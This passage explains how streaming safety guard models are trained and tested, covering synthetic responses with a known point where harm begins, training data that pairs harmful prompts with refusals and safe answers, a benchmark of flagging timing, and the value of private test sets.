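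Better labels address the bias towards early harm. For HaloGuard 2.0's second round of training, a language model wrote responses in which the harm began at a known point, so the developers did not have to estimate it. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, describes training data that pairs harmful prompts with refusals, safe alternatives and harmful answers, so that a guard cannot infer the verdict from the prompt alone.

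The same report introduces SingStreamBench, a benchmark that tests whether a guard stays silent during a harmless opening and reacts promptly when unsafe content appears, so a guard that flags everything at the first token would fail. Public tests like this become less informative once developers train on similar examples, so an operator also needs a private test set from its own service that reflects the service's languages, subjects and typical conversation lengths.
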